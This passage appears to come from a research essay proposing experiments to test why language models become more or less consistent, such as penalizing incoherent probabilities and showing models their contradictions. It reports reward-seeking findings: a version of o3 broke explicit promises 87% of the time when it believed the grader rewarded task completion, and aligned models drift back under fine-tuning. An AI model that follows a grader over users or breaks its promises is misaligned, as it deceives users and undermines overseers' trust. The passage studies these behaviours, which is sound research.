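Evidence from inside the models also favours this view. Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads, small components of the network, that carry a hint's influence to the answer. After training, resetting these heads still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, so the training had weakened the mechanism without removing it. Irpan and colleagues found that answer matching made Gemma 3 4B's internal numbers for the two prompts less alike even as its answers converged, so the penalized output could become more consistent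 without the computation behind it doing the same.

The historical figures are harder to explain. A narrow definition of what training penalized would cover Hitler but not the other 43. A broader one, such as any prompt that uses biographical facts to suggest an identity, would cover them all and still be specific enough to test. The new wordings and new sets of questions in Hejabi and colleagues' study would also fall outside a narrow definition but within a broader one that can still be tested.

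The transfer from jailbreaks to sycophancy and frustration is the clearest evidence against the view, because few people would have called these the same kind of inconsistency beforehand. But it comes from one model, and the comparison doesn't control for the effect of training a model on its own answers. In Gupta and colleagues' study, fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on its own answers, with no hints in the prompts, had two thirds of the effect that answer matching had on the trained hint. The same fine-tuning made Llama follow hints more. Some of the transfer between failures could therefore come from this kind of fine-tuning rather than from any pressure to be consistent.

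The wider effects are some further evidence against the word "only", but they don't show a general drive for consistency. Refusals spread to harmless requests and calm engagement spread to dangerous ones, so training seems to generalize the behaviour in its targets, whether or not this makes the model's answers more consistent. These studies also test little beyond changes of wording, context and framing. None trained a model to ignore hints and then checked whether it had fewer preference cycles or more coherent probabilities.

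## Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test with fairly few resources whether training against one kind of inconsistency also removes preference cycles. The result would count against only those of the four views that rule it out.

### What each view rules out

If capable agents repair their own inconsistencies, an agent should remove a contradiction that it knows about, that makes it worse off, and that it can easily fix. If an agent leaves a contradiction in place in an experiment that lacks one of these conditions, the result is weak evidence against the view.

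If training removes only what it penalizes, there should be no lasting fall in the kinds of inconsistency it never scored. To test this, researchers would have to list those kinds in advance. The weaker claim, that training's wider effects are hard to predict, rules out much less, because only an inconsistency that survived a strong, direct penalty would count against it.

If consistency comes with scale, larger models trained on more data should be at least as consistent as smaller ones with the same post-training. The view that failures become less consistent would be wrong if mistakes grew more alike between attempts as models improved and tasks got longer. That view implies nothing about preference cycles, so these experiments test it only if researchers repeat each question and report variation between attempts separately from mistakes that recur.

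| Experiment | Agents repair themselves | Training removes only what it penalizes | Consistency comes with scale | Failures become less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize incoherent probabilities, then count preference cycles | No firm prediction | Cycles stay | Cycles stay, since size is fixed | No prediction |
| Follow one model through its training | Gains appear once the model can change itself | Gains follow what each stage scores | Gains come gradually, mostly in pretraining | Answers vary more as reasoning gets longer |
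| Give a model a record of its contradictory choices | Cycles disappear from later conversations | Cycles stay | Cycles stay | No prediction |
| Put a price on repair | The model pays when repair is worth the price | The model pays only if training rewarded similar payments | No prediction | Decisions vary between attempts, more so on long tasks |
| Reward cycles, then stop | The model resists them and later removes them | Cycles stay until something penalizes them | Cycles fade as the model trains on more data | No prediction |

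### Opposed beliefs about what is rewarded

Post-training may already have taught a model to be consistent, through written instructions or through graders that reward consistent answers. A model that removes its contradictions could then be doing what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help distinguish such reward-seeking from self-repair.

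They fine-tune two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, users prefer g) − rate(grader prefers g, users prefer f),

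where f and g are the two styles and each rate is how often a copy uses f. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader even when users want something else.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because in trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), also reports tests on models trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it did worse with the model trained to please users.

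The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, before any safety training. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty, while others described the reverse. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

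Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward answers that agree across conversations, while users prefer a fresh judgment each time. A second copy would learn that graders reward fresh judgments and users prefer agreement. If preference cycles became rarer only in the first copy, the model would probably be following the grader. If they became rarer in both, it might have its own reason to remove them.

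The model might also have been trained on many documents about consistency. Training on either set of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises, probably because both sets discussed honesty. A third copy should therefore be trained on documents that discuss consistency but omit who rewards it.

### Penalize probabilities and count cycles

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) provides penalties for several kinds of incoherence. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest Dutch-book profit per dollar staked. If a system forecasts 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the penalty is 15 cents.

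Another penalty applies to purchases. Suppose a model spends $10 on basket A when basket B costs $9. At other prices, it spends $10 on B when A costs $8. Each time, it could have bought the other basket and kept some money, so the choices conflict. The conflict disappears if we compare each purchase only with baskets that cost less than 90% of the budget, which gives a penalty of 0.1. A third penalty covers investments with uncertain returns.

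Researchers could train several copies of one model with the penalty on probabilities, then measure their preference cycles and purchases. They would train other copies on the same questions for the same length of time without the penalty, because fine-tuning a model on its own answers can itself change the model's consistency.

If cycles fell much further in the penalized copies, training would have removed an inconsistency it never penalized. If they didn't fall, the result would be evidence against a general drive for consistency that training can strengthen. It would be weak evidence about self-repair, because the model can't change itself in this setup.

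A model might also avoid the penalty for inconsistency by following a trivial rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) points out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several consistency tests. Similarly, a model that always picks the longer description has no preference cycles. Researchers should therefore check that forecasts stay accurate and that the model keeps its clearest earlier preferences.

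Two studies have done part of this experiment. One of them, *Consistency Checks*, used a program to adjust GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. This made the forecasts more consistent on the relations that the program corrected, such as that between a statement and its negation, but not reliably on others. However, the program changed only the model's answers and left the model itself unchanged.

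*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 8B a better forecaster. The model's consistency violations, measured by the profit a bettor could make from them, fell by 15% overall. They fell by 75% on questions that joined two claims with "and", but rose on questions that paired a statement with its negation. The training did not target consistency, so this is a fairly good example of accuracy training that removes some contradictions and worsens others. Both studies concern probabilities, so neither shows the effect on preferences.

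A negative result could also come from the wording of the training data. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), language models learned facts about 512 renamed people. When the facts were phrased one way, the models got only about 1% of the unseen inverse and combined relations right. Another phrasing raised their accuracy, so researchers should vary the wording before they conclude that a penalty doesn't spread.

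### How many choices the test needs

Suppose 5% of triads (sets of three options) form cycles, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3%. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

independent triads. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The researchers should then expect about 75 cycles in one group and 45 in the other.

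If no two triads share a pair, this requires 4,500 pairs, and each pair should be tested several times in both orders. A list of 22 options contains 1,540 triads but only 231 pairs, so it requires far fewer comparisons. However, each pair belongs to 20 triads, so a single odd choice can create up to 20 cycles.

Shared pairs raise the number of triads needed. If triads come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 2,850. Andrews and Sarkar dealt with a similar problem in their stock forecasts by resampling whole dates to calculate their margins of error.

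All these triads measure only one trained copy. A copy trained with a different random seed could give a different result, so a claim about the training method needs several copies in each group.

### Follow one model through its training

Researchers can separate the effect of training from that of size by testing saved versions of the same model, and such versions are already public for some models. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, through 32 versions from pretraining and then through post-training. It measured the model's self-reports rather than its coherence. *Coopshift* (2026) studied cooperation in seven models, using a base, a fine-tuned and a further aligned version of each.

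The same approach would work for preference cycles and incoherent probabilities. If cycles became steadily rarer during pretraining and changed little afterwards, the improvement would probably come from learning more text, which would support the scale view. If they stayed equally common until preference tuning and then dropped, evidence from chat models would support the scale view much less. To test whether failures become less consistent, researchers would compare variation and steady mistakes before and after reasoning training. If variation fell on long tasks, and fell faster than steady mistakes did, that would be evidence against the view that failures become less consistent.

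The format of the questions is a serious confound. *Who Put the I in AI?* gave base versions plain text and post-trained versions a chat format, because base models don't follow chat formats. For one set of measurements, it avoided this problem by reading the model's probabilities the same way at every stage. A coherence test should do the same, especially since a difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between GLM-4.5's base and post-trained versions.

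Reasoning training poses a similar problem because it changes both the model's weights and how much it writes. Researchers should test the later versions with and without written reasoning.

Better forecasting can also be mistaken for a separate gain in coherence. Across 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by coherence and by accuracy. The guaranteed betting profit differed about a hundredfold between the best and worst models, while their average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Tests that use choices with no right answer avoid this problem.

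A model may repair its inconsistencies because it was told or trained to be consistent. OLMo's post-training data is public, so researchers could remove the examples that reward consistency, repeat post-training, and check whether the model still repairs its inconsistencies.

### Show a model its own contradictions

Researchers would first find cycles in a model's choices by asking each question many times, with the options in both orders. They would then save the choices in a memory file that the model can read and edit in every conversation, without describing them as contradictory or asking the model to be consistent. After the model had done some unrelated work, they would ask about the same pairs in new conversations, using different words. A control group would get false records of cycles among options that it ranks consistently.

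A model that copied its record would keep its real cycles and adopt the false ones, whereas a self-repairing model would break the real cycles and keep its existing ranking where the record was false. In a final round, the researchers would delete the original record and leave only the model's own notes. If the model had written down a ranking and still followed it, that would be good evidence for self-repair. If the cycles remained, that would be weaker evidence against it, because the model loses nothing by keeping them.

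Models have a strong tendency to copy earlier answers in their context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) put a model's randomly sampled choice into the conversation history, and the model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model.

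Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran something close to the control condition. Fifteen models chose between two responses, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When the conversation contained DeepSeek-R1's choice but not its reasons, the model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The true and false records should therefore contain equally detailed reasons, or the models may treat them differently just because one is more detailed.

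Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, found that GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more favourably after it wrote an essay praising him and less favourably after it wrote a critical one. The shifts were larger when they told the model that it could choose which essay to write. They compare this to the human drive for consistency, but accept that earlier text may influence later text in simpler ways. Either way, moving toward its latest statement wouldn't lead a model to repair a preference cycle. If it chose A over B, B over C and C over A, standing by all three choices would keep the cycle.

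### Put a price on repair

Stroganov's models could revise their instructions without giving anything up. Requiring a model to give up something else it prefers in order to make a repair would test how strongly it prefers the repair.

For example, an agent could spend 50 rounds buying supplies using a file of rules, two of which conflict and lose it 2 points a round. Repairing the conflict before the first round would save 100 points, so it is worthwhile if the repair deducts 90 points but not if it deducts 150. Researchers could vary the deduction between games, or take it in tokens from a fixed reasoning budget.

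Reinforcement learning rewards higher scores, so an agent that gives up 90 points to make its preferences consistent might only be following a trained habit. Researchers could add a conflict that loses the agent no points and see whether it still gives up points to resolve it. They could also offer, for fewer points, a rule that stops the losses from a harmful conflict without resolving it. An agent that always chose this rule would be avoiding losses rather than making its preferences coherent. Comparing copies of the agent that believe the grader counts points with copies that believe it doesn't would help show whether the agent gives up points to satisfy the grader.

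If an agent could explain the conflict and calculate the loss but still refused to give up 10 points for a repair, that would be strong evidence against self-repair in that agent. If it accepted the repair in a setting unlike any in its training, that would count against the training view, though researchers would need to know the training data well to establish that the setting was new. Researchers could repeat the game to see whether the decision varied between attempts, and use longer games with the same total loss to see whether it varied more on long tasks.

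The AI system could infer from the offer of a repair that the researchers want it to accept. They should therefore list the repair among other purchases, such as a faster supplier, without recommending it.

### Reward cycles, then stop

*The Value Axis* (2026) gave models arbitrary preferences by training 50 versions of Qwen3 8B, each to prefer one item, such as a bolt cutter. The versions chose their items 88% of the time on average, up from 27% before training. The same method could teach a model the cycle of parrot, bicycle and holiday. A control group would learn the same number of new preferences, but these would form a ranking.

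Once training stops, the model can't return to its old preferences unless its weights change again. Researchers could train it further on mathematics, which doesn't directly penalize preference cycles, or on examples it writes itself. They would then compare how quickly cycles and rankings disappear.

Models would probably return to some of their earlier behaviour even without self-repair. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning moves aligned models back toward their pretraining behaviour, especially models that are large or had more pretraining data. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), pretraining has a stronger influence than alignment because it uses far more data. If cycles and rankings disappeared equally fast, that influence would be enough to explain both.

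Cycles might also disappear faster because they are harder for a network to store. A network can store a ranking as one value per option, but it has to learn a cycle pair by pair. For the same reason, slow learning at the start wouldn't prove that the model was resisting. If researchers repeated the experiment with base models, which haven't learned an assistant's goals, and cycles disappeared just as quickly, the cause would more likely be how networks learn than an agent's wish to be consistent. That result would still count against the claim that only a penalty removes inconsistencies.

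It would be evidence against self-repair if cycles lasted through further training and the model left them in place when it wrote its own examples. The evidence for self-repair would be strongest if even the copy of the model that believed graders prefer cycles wrote examples that restored a ranking.
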